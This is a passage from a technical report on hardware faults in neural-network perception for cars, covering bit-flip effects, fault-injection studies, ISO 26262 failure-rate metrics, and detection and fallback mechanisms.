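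Newer chips may be less vulnerable to soft errors. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) calculated that moving this small accelerator from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre manufacturing process would cut its silent errors by a factor of 3.3 on average, because the newer storage cells collect less charge from each particle that strikes them. However, brief glitches in the logic between storage cells cause a growing share of soft errors, and an analysis that omits them overestimates the chip's reliability.

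As a chip ages over the years, its transistors switch more slowly and the current shifts metal atoms in its wires, thinning some connections. A circuit that has become slightly too slow will fail first under the worst conditions, such as a low supply voltage, so ageing can cause intermittent faults that later become permanent. Some manufacturing defects also cause intermittent faults. The flaw may be so small that the chip passes its factory tests and gives wrong results only for certain inputs or at certain temperatures.

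### Silent data corruption in data centres

The best-known evidence on such defects comes from data centres. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Google engineers reported that a few processor cores per several thousand machines computed wrong results without any error signal. In the same year, Meta engineers described a server processor that returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, although it computed some other powers correctly. A program used the result as a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and lost the data.

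At Google's rate, a fleet of a million cars would contain hundreds with a defective core, but that rate may not apply to cars. It describes server CPUs, whereas perception runs mainly on GPUs and accelerators. Servers run around the clock at a steady temperature, while a car's computer may run for an hour a day but must withstand heat, frost and vibration for 15 years. Chips for cars also go through additional tests. Some of these differences would raise the rate and others would lower it, and carmakers do not seem to have published a comparable survey of their own fleets.

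Hardware faults also have different consequences in cars and data centres. A detector can tolerate many small numerical errors that would be unacceptable in a database. But a car often has no second computer running the same network on the same image, so it can't repeat a suspicious computation on another machine as a data-centre operator can. In both settings, a chip can pass its tests and run normally but still produce wrong results for particular inputs.

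### One flipped bit in two formats

How much damage a flip does depends heavily on the number format. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is

± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

The number 0.5 has the stored exponent 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, and changes the value to 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the last fraction bit changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006.

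The direction of the flip matters too. Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and flipping that bit to 1 nearly always makes the number enormous or invalid. Larger numbers have a 1 there, and flipping it to 0 shrinks them almost to zero. Most numbers in a network are close to zero, so the more harmful flip, from 0 to 1, is also the more common. Li and colleagues found that changes from 0 to 1 in the high exponent bits were the most likely to alter the network's answer. In 16-bit floating point, which has only five exponent bits, flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is still far too large but much smaller than the roughly 10^38 that the same flip produces in 32-bit floating point.

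A bit flip in an 8-bit integer can cause only a limited error. The integer 21 is 00010101 in binary. The top bit, the sign bit, is worth −128, so flipping it gives 10010101, or −107. If each integer step stands for 0.0472, as in the earlier quantisation example, the activation changes from 0.99 to −5.06. No flip in this byte can move the activation outside the range of about −6 to 6.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, give a general rule for how much a flipped bit changes a value. A flip in the top bit changes it by the full limit set for that layer, a flip in the next bit by half the limit, and so on. Doubling the limit therefore doubles the average error. This explains why two teams that quantised their networks differently got results that seemed to contradict each other. In one study, accuracy collapsed once one bit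 in 10 million was wrong, and in the other it held up until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of numeric range by comparing two 32-bit formats that differ only in the position of the binary point. Flipping one particular high bit changed an image classifier's answer in 26.65% of runs with the format that could represent numbers up to about 2 million, but in only 0.22% with the format that could represent numbers up to 32.

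Quantisation to 8 bits reduces precision but gives some protection against hardware faults. The protection is incomplete because the scale that converts a layer's integers back to real numbers is usually a floating-point number, and a bit flip in its exponent would corrupt the whole layer.

### How a fault can disappear

A wrong value passes through many steps before it reaches the planner, and some of them can shrink or remove the error. Suppose the flip from 0.99 to −5.06 happens just before a ReLU activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer then receives 0 instead of 0.99, a much smaller error. If the correct value was negative and stays negative after the flip, ReLU removes the error completely.

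Many networks also contain max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small group. A value that is wrongly low is discarded if another value in its group is larger. Li and colleagues found that ReLU and pooling together masked 84% of the errors in AlexNet, an early image classifier, before they reached the last layer. Of the errors that reached it, about 5.5% changed the top label.

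ReLU and max pooling do not remove a value as large as 1.7 × 10^38, because ReLU lets positive numbers through and max pooling selects the largest. An activation function that caps its output at 6 reduces the value to 6, and engineers can add such limits on purpose. Without a cap, the next layer may multiply the value by 3 and exceed the largest number that the 32-bit format can represent. The chip then stores infinity. If a later step subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is "not a number" (NaN), and so is the result of any further arithmetic on it. A NaN confidence score fails the comparison with the threshold, so the software discards the box, as it would if the road were empty.

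The rest of the driving system can mask errors that reach the perception network's output. If a tracker has followed a cyclist for two seconds, it can estimate the cyclist's position in one frame where the detector misses the cyclist. A second sensor or network may also still detect the object. NVIDIA's DriveAV software, for example, had a separate network to find drivable space. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) removed obstacles from the output of DriveAV's object perception software, and they credit the drivable-space network with keeping the car safe.

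Later frames can fail to mask an error in two important cases. A tracker can't bridge a missed detection of a pedestrian who has just come into view, because it has no track for that person yet. Later frames also don't help if the fault persists, since a wrong weight or a damaged multiplier affects them too and may cause the same miss again. Jha and colleagues found that even transient GPU faults sometimes had lasting effects, with an object misclassified for up to eight frames in a row, about a second at the 7.5 frames per second they used.

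### Random fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately introducing faults to see their effect. In the simplest version, engineers flip a random bit at a random moment and compare the output with that of a fault-free run.

Li and colleagues injected faults into a simulated accelerator running four image classifiers. Tyagi and colleagues injected faults using the detailed circuit description of a commercial accelerator. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) changed numbers inside the network without modelling a chip. Jha and colleagues corrupted the results of GPU instructions while the DriveAV software drove a simulated car.

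| Team | Fault | Network or system | Injections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One bit in an arithmetic unit | AlexNet, 32-bit | 3,000 per storage element | Top label changed in 0.38% |
| Tyagi and colleagues | One bit in the accelerator's circuits | Two image classifiers and a speech recogniser | Over 2 million per network | Silent errors above the ASIL D limit |
| Gräfe and colleagues | One bit in a weight | RetinaNet, an object detector | One per image | Wrong detections in 4.2% |
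| Gräfe and colleagues | One exponent bit in a weight | VGG-16, an image classifier | One per image | Wrong output in 11.8% |
| Jha and colleagues | One or two bits in a GPU result | DriveAV on three motorway routes | 2,400 | Wrong control commands in 1.9%, no hazards |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the teams injected different faults and counted different outcomes. The 11.8% for VGG-16 looks high mainly because Gräfe and colleagues flipped only exponent bits. The top bit is one of the eight exponent bits, or 12.5% of them, so the result is about what one would expect if nearly every flip of the top bit spoiled the output and hardly any other flip did.

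An average per image can also mislead when the fault is in a weight. The 4.2% for RetinaNet could mean that every faulty weight spoils about one image in 24, or that about one faulty weight in 24 spoils every image. The second case would be far worse in a car, because a tracker can bridge an occasional miss but not a permanent one. It is also probably closer to the truth, since the harm comes mostly from a few bit positions.

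Later studies are broadly consistent with earlier ones. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 update by Li, Hari and colleagues, lists results from several teams in which roughly 0.1% to 1.6% of injected faults changed a network's output. The lowest figure, 0.09%, is for a driving model from comma.ai, which sells driver-assistance equipment.

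The likelihood that a hardware fault causes a silent error depends strongly on where in the chip it occurs. In the Arm accelerator, the unit that directs data to and from the arithmetic circuits was the most vulnerable. The unit that applies activation functions takes up almost the same area but caused far fewer silent errors. All four sizes of the accelerator failed to meet the limit that Tyagi and colleagues derived from ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level. The silent-error rate rose with size, and even the largest version has only 256 multiply-accumulate units, far fewer than a car's perception computer. None of the three networks was made for driving, so the result is more a warning about unprotected accelerators than an estimate of the error rate in any car.

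Random faults made DriveAV crash or hang in 7.35% of the injections, almost four times the share that produced wrong control commands. A crash is easier to detect than a wrong command, but perception stops until the software restarts. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) measured how missing images affect driving by connecting Jetson boards to a driving simulator and dropping camera frames at random. The car completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres with 1% of the frames missing, but only 55% with 10% missing. When following another vehicle, it still succeeded in 94% of runs with 10% missing.

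Yuan and Kurdahi also flipped one, three or five bits in the perception, planning or control software. Faults in perception generally did the least harm and faults in control the most, since no later stage can correct a wrong steering command. This result is reassuring about transient faults in perception but provides little evidence about permanent ones, which most injection studies leave out.

### Guided search

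Random tests seldom hit the worst combination of fault and timing, so some teams use software to search for it. Jha and colleagues ran such a search on Baidu's Apollo, using three simulated urban routes. They injected each fault by forcing a single output of a software module to a wrong value for one frame, rather than by flipping individual bits. For example, a fault could remove an obstacle or set the throttle to its maximum.

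Each route had 98,400 possible faults, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. In under four hours, the search picked out 561 faults across the three routes as critical. In simulation, 460 of these (82%) led to a hazard, and 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. Random single corruptions of the module outputs had caused no hazards.

The critical faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. On one route, these were the frames where a pedestrian first entered the car's model of its surroundings and where the car began to brake. A fault when the pedestrian first appeared could remove them from the model before the car had started tracking them. Throttle commands were the most frequent target, accounting for 24% of the critical faults, while the object class determined from all sensors combined accounted for 15%. The search for critical faults never selected the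 object class from the camera alone, presumably because the other sensors could correct an error in it.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, searched for harmful faults inside a network. Their tool, STAFI, looks for pairs of bits in the weights of Supercombo, the network in comma.ai's openpilot, and for the moments when flipping them does the most damage. Openpilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance while a human driver supervises. The team ran 400 one-minute simulations in four traffic situations:

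| Bits and timing | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random bits, random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected bits, random time | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected bits, selected time | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Runs with random flips were almost indistinguishable from runs with no fault. Choosing which bits to flip accounted for most of the difference between selected and random flips, and choosing when to flip them added a little. When both were chosen, the first hazard came 3.6 seconds after the flip on average. A newer version of openpilot with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights was also vulnerable. In two of the traffic situations, selected flips led to an unsafe distance in 35% of runs and a lane departure in 50%.

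Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI found 29.56 times more hazardous faults than the strongest method they compared it with. This ratio appears to come from adding each method's two hazard rates and dividing STAFI's total, 118.25, by the other method's, 4. If so, it reflects how often simulated drives went wrong rather than the number of harmful bits, and the same few bits may account for many of those drives.

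Error-correcting memory could also prevent these faults from affecting perception. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) explains that a common type corrects single bit flips and detects double ones. Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because such memory can't correct them, but this is true only if both bits are in the same protected block, and the memory would still detect the error. If the bits were in different blocks, it would correct both. The simulated collisions therefore apply to a computer that lacks this protection or doesn't respond to detected errors.

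### Two different quantities

Random injection suggests that nearly all faults are harmless, while guided search produces a collision in most of its runs. These results can both be right, because random injection estimates the average effect of a fault and guided search looks for the worst cases.

According to Zhao and colleagues, a modern driver-assistance network can have more than 53 billion possible double flips. If a million of them were as harmful as the ones STAFI found, a random double flip would be harmful about once in 53,000 tries, and 400 random runs would have about a 99% chance of missing them all. A good search could still find harmful double flips within hours.

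A failure-rate estimate needs the average. In its general form, it is a sum over every possible fault:

hazard rate = sum of (rate of the fault × probability that it causes a hazard)

If all bits are equally likely to flip, the rate of hazards from bit flips is the total flip rate multiplied by the average probability that a flip causes a hazard. Random injection measures that probability. Tyagi and colleagues estimated their accelerator's silent errors this way, sampling fault locations evenly and weighting the result by how often its storage cells flip. The 82% from guided search is the share of the search's predictions that came true. It doesn't measure how likely a car is to suffer one of those faults, so it can't be used in this calculation.

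Random fault injection can put an upper bound on the hazard rate even when it produces no hazards. With no hazards in 2,400 injections, the average probability that an injected fault causes a hazard is below 3/2,400, or 0.125%, with 95% confidence. Assuming 1,000 bit flips per billion hours in the unprotected parts of a GPU, this bound implies at most 1.25 hazards per billion hours.

That limit applies only to driving like that in the test, where the simulated car stayed in its lane on three motorway routes and usually had plenty of room. The average probability that a fault causes a hazard would be higher in a city, where people step into the road. A purely random campaign has to be very large to cover such moments. Suppose 1% of driving time is critical, and a random fault causes a hazard in 0.5% of cases during that time and never at other times. The average is then 0.005%, so engineers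 would need about 60,000 random injections to expect three hazards.

Guided search can reduce the number of injections needed. If it first identifies the critical moments, engineers can inject random faults only then, expect three hazards after 600 injections, and multiply the resulting hazard rate by 1%, the share of time that such moments take up. Jha and colleagues propose a similar use of their critical frames. The estimate is too low if the search misses some critical moments, so a smaller number of injections at other times is still worthwhile.

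Guided search has other uses that don't depend on probability. It can show designers which bits or modules to protect first. It also matters for security, because an attacker who can alter memory will not choose bits at random.

### A permanent failure with a systematic cause

Neither method covers a failure that affects many cars for the same reason. An example is the short circuit at power-up in Tesla's car computers, which led to recall 25V-002 of 239,382 cars. Tesla estimated that 2% of them, about 4,800, had the defect.

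Tesla first noticed a rise in computer replacements on November 21, 2024. Over the next month, its engineers traced the problem to cold weather combined with certain software releases and hardware configurations. This combination could increase a reverse current on the board until a power component failed. By December 30, the company had counted 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

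The damage in each car was permanent, since a shorted computer needs replacing. The cause was systematic, so cars with the same software and hardware faced the same risk in the cold. Tesla removed the risk with a software update that changes the power-up sequence.

Tesla's *Update Vehicle Software or Replace Car Computer* (2025) instructs mechanics to replace the computer if the car has logged a fault in either of two electronic fuses, "autopilot1" and "autopilot2", or a problem with the camera power supply. This fits Electrek's report that the whole computer fails, not just the rear-view camera image.

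The failure happened at power-up, usually before the car was moving, and drivers could see it because the screen was blank when they selected reverse. The recall is therefore weak evidence about corrupted perception, but much stronger evidence about failure-rate estimates. If the recalled cars had been driven for an average of 300 hours each, 887 failures would amount to about 12,000 per billion hours. Li and colleagues cite a limit of 10 per billion hours for soft errors in a car's entire main chip. A calculation based on random bit flips would not have predicted the higher rate, because it assumes that faults occur independently in each car, and here a software release and a cold month put thousands of cars at risk together.

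## Detecting faults and falling back safely

Under the fourth premise, hardware faults are acceptable as long as the system detects or corrects the harmful ones in time. The most harmful bit flips that Zhao and colleagues found in openpilot led to a first hazard after 3.6 seconds on average. A check that finds such a fault within a second would usually leave the car time to slow down, but one that runs once a minute would not.

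### Failure rates and the three hardware metrics

Engineers express failure rates in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has three metrics for random hardware faults, and Texas Instruments (2020) lists their targets:

| Metric | What it measures | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
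| Single-point fault metric (SPFM) | Share of faults that can't cause harm on their own, because they are harmless or a safety mechanism handles them | ≥ 90% | ≥ 97% | ≥ 99% |
| Latent fault metric (LFM) | Share of the remaining faults that don't stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous | ≥ 60% | ≥ 80% | ≥ 90% |
| Probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) | Rate of random failures that defeat a safety goal, such as "don't miss a pedestrian" | ≤ 100 FIT | ≤ 100 FIT | ≤ 10 FIT |

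A broken error-correction circuit is a typical latent fault. It does no harm until a bit flips and nothing corrects it. But a safety mechanism can also cause harm directly, as *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms* points out. For instance, a faulty error-correction circuit might flip a correct bit.

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a computer keeps 20 million 8-bit weights in 160 megabits of memory, and bits flip at a rate of 200 FIT per megabit. One flip in a hundred is dangerous, and the safety mechanisms have a diagnostic coverage of 97%, which means that they catch 97% of the dangerous flips:

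160 × 200 = 32,000 FIT of bit flips

32,000 × 0.01 = 320 FIT of dangerous flips

320 × 0.03 = 9.6 FIT of dangerous flips that nothing catches

In a fleet of a million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, about 32 bits would flip every day. A dangerous flip would go uncaught about once every 104 days.

The result is just under the 10 FIT target for ASIL D, but it depends heavily on the assumed 1%:

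| Dangerous share of flips | Left after 97% coverage | Coverage needed for 10 FIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.96 FIT | 69% |
| 1% | 9.6 FIT | 96.9% |
| 2% | 19.2 FIT | 98.4% |
| 5% | 48 FIT | 99.4% |

Fault injection doesn't show which row is right. In most of the random tests described earlier, about 0.1% to 4.2% of faults changed a network's output. The share of dangerous faults should be lower, because many changed outputs are harmless on the road, but estimating how much lower requires simulating the driving as well.

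The 10 FIT must also cover the other hardware that the safety goal depends on. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit that uses 3 FIT and leaves the rest for other components. In the earlier example, the weights would leave only 0.4 FIT for the processor, the power supply and everything else.

The SPFM target is much easier to meet here than the PMHF target. *ACCESS* (2024) gives the SPFM formula as one minus the rate of uncovered dangerous faults divided by the total fault rate of the safety-related hardware. With 48 FIT left over, the SPFM is 1 − 48 ÷ 32,000, or 99.85%, although the PMHF is almost five times too high. If 1% of faults were dangerous and the chip had no protection, the SPFM would still be exactly 99%. Harmless flips raise the SPFM, so a supplier that quotes only this figure for a chip running neural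 networks is saying little about its safety.

### What each mechanism covers

| Mechanism | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in a stored word | Wrong results that the chip computes and then stores | About 12.5% more memory |
| Lockstep cores | Faults that change one core's output | Faults that affect both cores alike | A second core |
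| Self-tests | Permanent faults | Transient faults | Start-up time or a little computing time |
| Checksums | Large errors in matrix multiplication | Small errors and other operations | A few per cent more time for most networks |
| Activation limits | Values far outside the normal range | Wrong values within it | About 0.5% more arithmetic |
| Duplicate inference | Transient faults in either run | Faults that affect both runs alike | Up to twice the computing |
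| Temperature monitor | Overheating, before the chip slows down | Every other fault | Very little |
| Deadline monitor | Late or missing outputs | Wrong outputs that arrive on time | Very little |

#### Memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each word. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A flipped bit causes mismatches in a unique combination of groups, which identifies it. The usual code needs eight check bits for 64 data bits, which matches the 12.5% extra capacity that *UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) cites for conventional error-correcting memory.

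Error-correcting memory can detect two flipped bits in a word but can't correct them. When it reports such an error in a network weight, the software can reload the weight from storage. If the error is in an activation, the software can discard the frame. Three flipped bits can look like one, and the memory may then change a correct bit without reporting an error.

Several teams have tried to protect weights without extra memory. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults* (Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues, 2025) uses the last bit of each 32-bit weight as a parity bit, set so that the weight always contains an even number of ones. If the software finds an odd number, it replaces the weight with zero, which is close to the true value of most weights. When the team flipped random bits in nine image classifiers, accuracy held up until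 about one bit in 100,000 was wrong, up to a thousand times the error rate the unprotected networks could tolerate.

Parity can't detect two flips in the same weight. At the highest tolerable error rate, a network with 88 million weights would have about four such pairs. The experiments also never flipped the top exponent bit, where a flip does the most damage. Parity detects a single flip there as easily as anywhere else, so the omission probably understates parity's benefit at low error rates.

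Those error rates are far above what radiation causes. In the illustrative memory, one wrong bit in 100,000 means 1,600 flips, which radiation would take about 5,700 years of continuous operation to cause. For soft errors, the effect of a single flip is the important result. High error rates are more relevant to memory that is failing because its voltage is too low.

The same caution applies to *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, which adds check bits to each 16-bit weight and sets the weight to zero if two bits are wrong. When each bit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, a small network that reads handwritten digits scored 23% without protection, 98.3% with ordinary error correction and 98.9% with zeroing added. The method needs 47.5% more chip area, compared with 200% more for keeping three copies.

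Hassan and Rehman fit five check bits inside a 16-bit weight by giving up some precision. Five bits can't distinguish every possible error, so the code protects the sign and the upper exponent bits most strongly and leaves the three least important bits unprotected. On everyday images, the three networks they tested lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. In their tests, an older method of the same kind cut one network's accuracy from 79.6% to 1.0% without any injected faults. Protection that changes the weights also changes the deployed model, so the protected model needs its own back-to-back test.

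#### Lockstep and duplicate inference

Lockstep suits small processors, such as the four pairs of cores in Orin's safety island, but duplicating a large GPU in the same way would take too much silicon and power. Even a certified microcontroller depends on software to detect some faults. *Assurance Benefits of ISO 26262 compliant Microcontrollers for safety-critical Avionics* (2018) explains that the chip's manufacturer divides fault detection between built-in circuits and software checks and tells customers how to use both.

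A team can instead run the whole network twice on one GPU and compare the outputs. If both runs use the same inference engine and its arithmetic is repeatable, the outputs should match bit for bit, and any difference indicates a fault. However, a damaged multiplier may cause the same error in both runs unless the second run uses different hardware units. Using a different engine for each run avoids this problem, but the comparison then needs a tolerance because the outputs differ even without a fault.

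Some designs build fault checks into the accelerator. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) reports that one such design has detection coverage above 98% and, at low fault rates, keeps network accuracy close to that of full duplication.

A small second network can also check the main network's outputs for signs of a fault. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) trained one to recognise the patterns of class scores that faulty weights produce, and it detected errors with over 90% accuracy. However, the training data was balanced between faulty and fault-free cases, whereas almost every frame in a car is fault-free. If 5% of fault-free frames triggered an alarm, a system running at ten frames a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. The software could wait for several alarms in a row before responding, since a wrong weight affects every frame,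 but this would delay detection.

#### Checksums

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplications, which software can check without repeating them. Suppose the chip multiplies these two matrices:

| A | B | A × B |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and the rows of B to 11 and 15. Multiplying these sums in pairs and adding the products gives 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, which is also the sum of the four numbers in the result. If a fault turns the 50 into 58, the result adds up to 142 and the check fails.

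Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, reduced the time added by error checking by choosing a checksum method for each layer. In layers where the GPU spends much of its time waiting for memory, idle arithmetic units can do the checking. The added time fell from 5.3% to 3.5% for a large image classifier, and from 17% to 4.6% for a small video network. Duplicating the computation took over 70% more time on the largest matrices.

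Cano-Páez and colleagues write that checksums don't necessarily protect the stored weights. This is true if the software recomputes the sums of the weights each time, because a corrupted weight then affects both sides of the comparison. Kosaian and Rashmi describe computing these sums once, before deployment, so a weight that changes later will no longer match them.

In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the check needs a threshold. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) measured these differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications in a 16-bit format and set the threshold to allow one false alarm per million multiplications. The check then caught 304 of 400 flipped exponent bits, or 76%, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It caught none of 600 flips in the lowest fraction bits.

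*V-ABFT* (2026) reports better results with a different method of setting the threshold. The method detected every flip in the top four exponent bits, with no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration. Khosla's 76% covers all eight exponent bits, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Even one false alarm per million multiplications may be too many for a car. A network that does 100 multiplications per frame at ten frames a second would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. The software can repeat the multiplication before it reacts to an alarm. A different result indicates a transient fault, while the same result indicates either harmless rounding or a permanent fault.

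Khosla also cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, in which 32-bit checksums missed 14 of 15 data-centre machines known to compute wrong results, apparently because the errors were too small. This is less worrying in a car, because a perception network tolerates most small errors, but a defective chip can still pass the check for a long time.

Quantised networks largely avoid the threshold problem. Integer sums are exact, so any mismatch indicates a fault, as long as the software compares the sums before the chip rescales them to 8 bits.

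#### Limits on activation values

The most harmful bit flips in floating-point networks usually produce enormous numbers, which are easy to recognise. Engineers run training images through the network and record the range of activations in each layer. In the car, the software checks for values outside those ranges.

*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, a tool that replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit so that the network can continue instead of running again. A car may not have time for a second run. In the paper's example, a detector needs 25.5 ms of the 33 ms available per frame, so it can't run twice.

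Ranger was tested by flipping single bits in the results of computations, on the assumption that error-correcting codes or parity protected the memory. It reduced the share of flips that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% in six classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in two networks that steer a car. Most of the remaining errors in the steering networks came from one whose last step magnifies small deviations. Ranger added about 0.5% more arithmetic and did not reduce accuracy. The fault tests used only ten inputs per network.

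In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) also flipped bits in the weights of 32-bit floating-point classifiers. For 98.9% to 100% of the wrong labels, at least one activation was out of range. Setting such activations to zero reduced wrong labels to about 1% or less, while Ranger's method was much less effective against faulty weights. On traffic-camera images, the most common dangerous error from weight faults was labelling a pedestrian as a car, and zeroing out-of-range activations prevented more than 99% of these errors.

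When no fault has occurred, setting out-of-range activations to zero may do more harm than Ranger's method of replacing them with the nearest limit. An unusual scene can push a healthy activation past its limit, and zeroing then erases the signal, whereas Ranger preserves most of it. This should be rare, since healthy values exceeded the limits in 5 of 50,000 cases in one of Chen and colleagues' networks. But those rare cases may well include the unusual objects that are most important for a car to detect.

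Range limits designed for older networks don't fully protect transformers, which rely on attention layers. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) show that a single bit flip can fill a detector's output with nonexistent objects, and that the older limits remove only some of them. They added limits inside the attention layers and tested two transformer detectors on driving and everyday images. For one detector, faulty outputs fell to nearly 0% after flips in activations and below about 3% after flips in weights. The other, despite its closely related design, needed a different combination of limits.

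These figures don't apply to 8-bit networks, where activations can't leave their range and a range check therefore detects nothing. Checksums suit these networks better.

#### Self-tests and monitors

At start-up, a chip can feed stored patterns through its circuits and compare the results with the correct ones. This finds permanent faults, including latent ones in the safety mechanisms. It can miss intermittent faults and defects that affect calculations only with certain numbers, like the one in Meta's server processor.

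While the car is driving, the software can run a stored test image through the network and compare the result with a saved copy of the correct output. The test detects a permanent fault only if processing the image uses the damaged circuit. If the test takes 40 ms and runs once a second, it uses 4% of the processor's time, and a car at 30 m/s can travel 30 m before the next test.

A temperature monitor can alert the planner before the chip starts throttling, so that the car slows down before perception is delayed. A deadline monitor, or watchdog, is a timer on a separate chip that reacts if a regularly scheduled message is late or missing. The message should include the capture time of the latest processed image, because a program that has stopped processing new images may still send messages on time.

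### Two computers with the same weakness

A car that detects a fault in its computer still needs a trustworthy output, so designers often add a second computer. As an illustration, suppose each computer fails at a rate of 10,000 FIT, or once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both computers fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, or 0.1 FIT. If 2% of failures have a common cause that disables both computers, the rate of double failures is 200 FIT, about 2,000 times higher. Even a small share of common-cause failures therefore cancels most of the benefit of a second computer.

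Engineers divide the car into fault-containment regions to find single faults that could affect several subsystems. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) defines a region as a set of subsystems that share resources and that a single fault can affect. Two computers on one coolant loop are in the same region, even if they have separate power supplies, because a pump failure can affect both.

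Identical computers also share any flaws in their design. Two identical computers in one car would both have been exposed to the power-up fault behind Tesla's recall 25V-002 on the same cold morning. If both run the same network on the same image, both will miss the pedestrian with the mattress, and comparing their outputs will not reveal the error.

Diverse channels reduce this problem by using different chips, networks or sensors. For example, one channel could find objects in camera images while the other looks for obstacles in lidar data. If each misses 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss only 0.01%. But some pedestrians are difficult for any sensor to detect, such as someone half hidden behind a parked van. If half of each channel's misses are these same pedestrians, both channels miss about 0.5% of all pedestrians, so adding the second channel only halves the number missed.

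Diverse channels can also disagree. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both, but if it brakes only when they agree, it fails to brake when either one misses an obstacle. A third channel allows a majority vote but requires another set of hardware.

### The simplex design

A backup can do less than the main system. The simplex design has a high-performance controller that isn't fully trusted, a simpler controller that engineers can verify, and a safety monitor that decides which one controls the system. Nesti and colleagues built it for a swinging pendulum and a small rover with a camera and lidar. Their architecture can also switch controllers when the neural network misses a deadline.

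The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. For the pendulum, engineers can calculate the set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller will always restore balance. For a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a 0.2-second reaction, the corresponding limit is a distance:

distance = 0.2 × speed + speed² ÷ 16

This gives about 8 m at 10 m/s and 62 m at 30 m/s. If an obstacle in the car's path comes closer than that and the main controller isn't braking, the simple controller has to take over.

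The pendulum's sensors measure its angle directly, but a car's monitor must first detect the obstacle. If it relies on the same network as the main controller, it will miss the same pedestrian and fail to intervene. It needs its own sensor and a simpler detection method, such as checking whether lidar points rise above the road ahead. This check can't distinguish a pedestrian from a cardboard box, so the monitor may brake for both.

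Nesti and colleagues run both controllers on one chip, which saves space and power but means that overheating or a voltage dip can affect both. NVIDIA's Orin platform for automated and assisted driving has a more layered design. NVIDIA rates the chip at ASIL B overall but ASIL D for systematic faults, and rates its safety island at ASIL D. Under the ISO 26262 targets, ASIL B permits ten times as many dangerous random failures as ASIL D. If the main chip fails, the separate Infineon microcontroller in the development kit can keep running, but the safety island may not. Neither can run the perception networks, so this layout is more useful for stopping the car than for keeping it driving.

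### What the car can still do

Once the system has detected a fault, the car's options depend on what still works. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reports that the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, which means continuing with reduced functions, for software at ASIL C, and adds independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D. The times below are for a car travelling at 30 m/s and are illustrative:

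| Fallback | What must still work | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced speed | Perception, even if slow, and the brakes | A few seconds |
| Smaller network | The chip, its memory and the sensors | One frame if the network is already in memory |
| Driver handover | Perception and steering until the driver has control | About 10 seconds |
| Stop in the lane | Brakes, steering and a recent picture of the road | 4 to 10 seconds |
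| Stop on the hard shoulder | Perception to the side and rear, steering and brakes | 30 seconds or more |

Slowing down helps most when detections are correct but late. In the earlier example of a lorry detected at 70 m, a car at 30 m/s had 0.46 seconds to spare. At 15 m/s, it needs only 14 m to brake and has 3.7 seconds to spare. But slowing down doesn't help if the detector never detects the lorry.

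A smaller network can keep up on a throttled chip, but it usually misses more objects, so the car should normally slow down as well. Switching networks won't help if the fault is in an arithmetic unit that both use.

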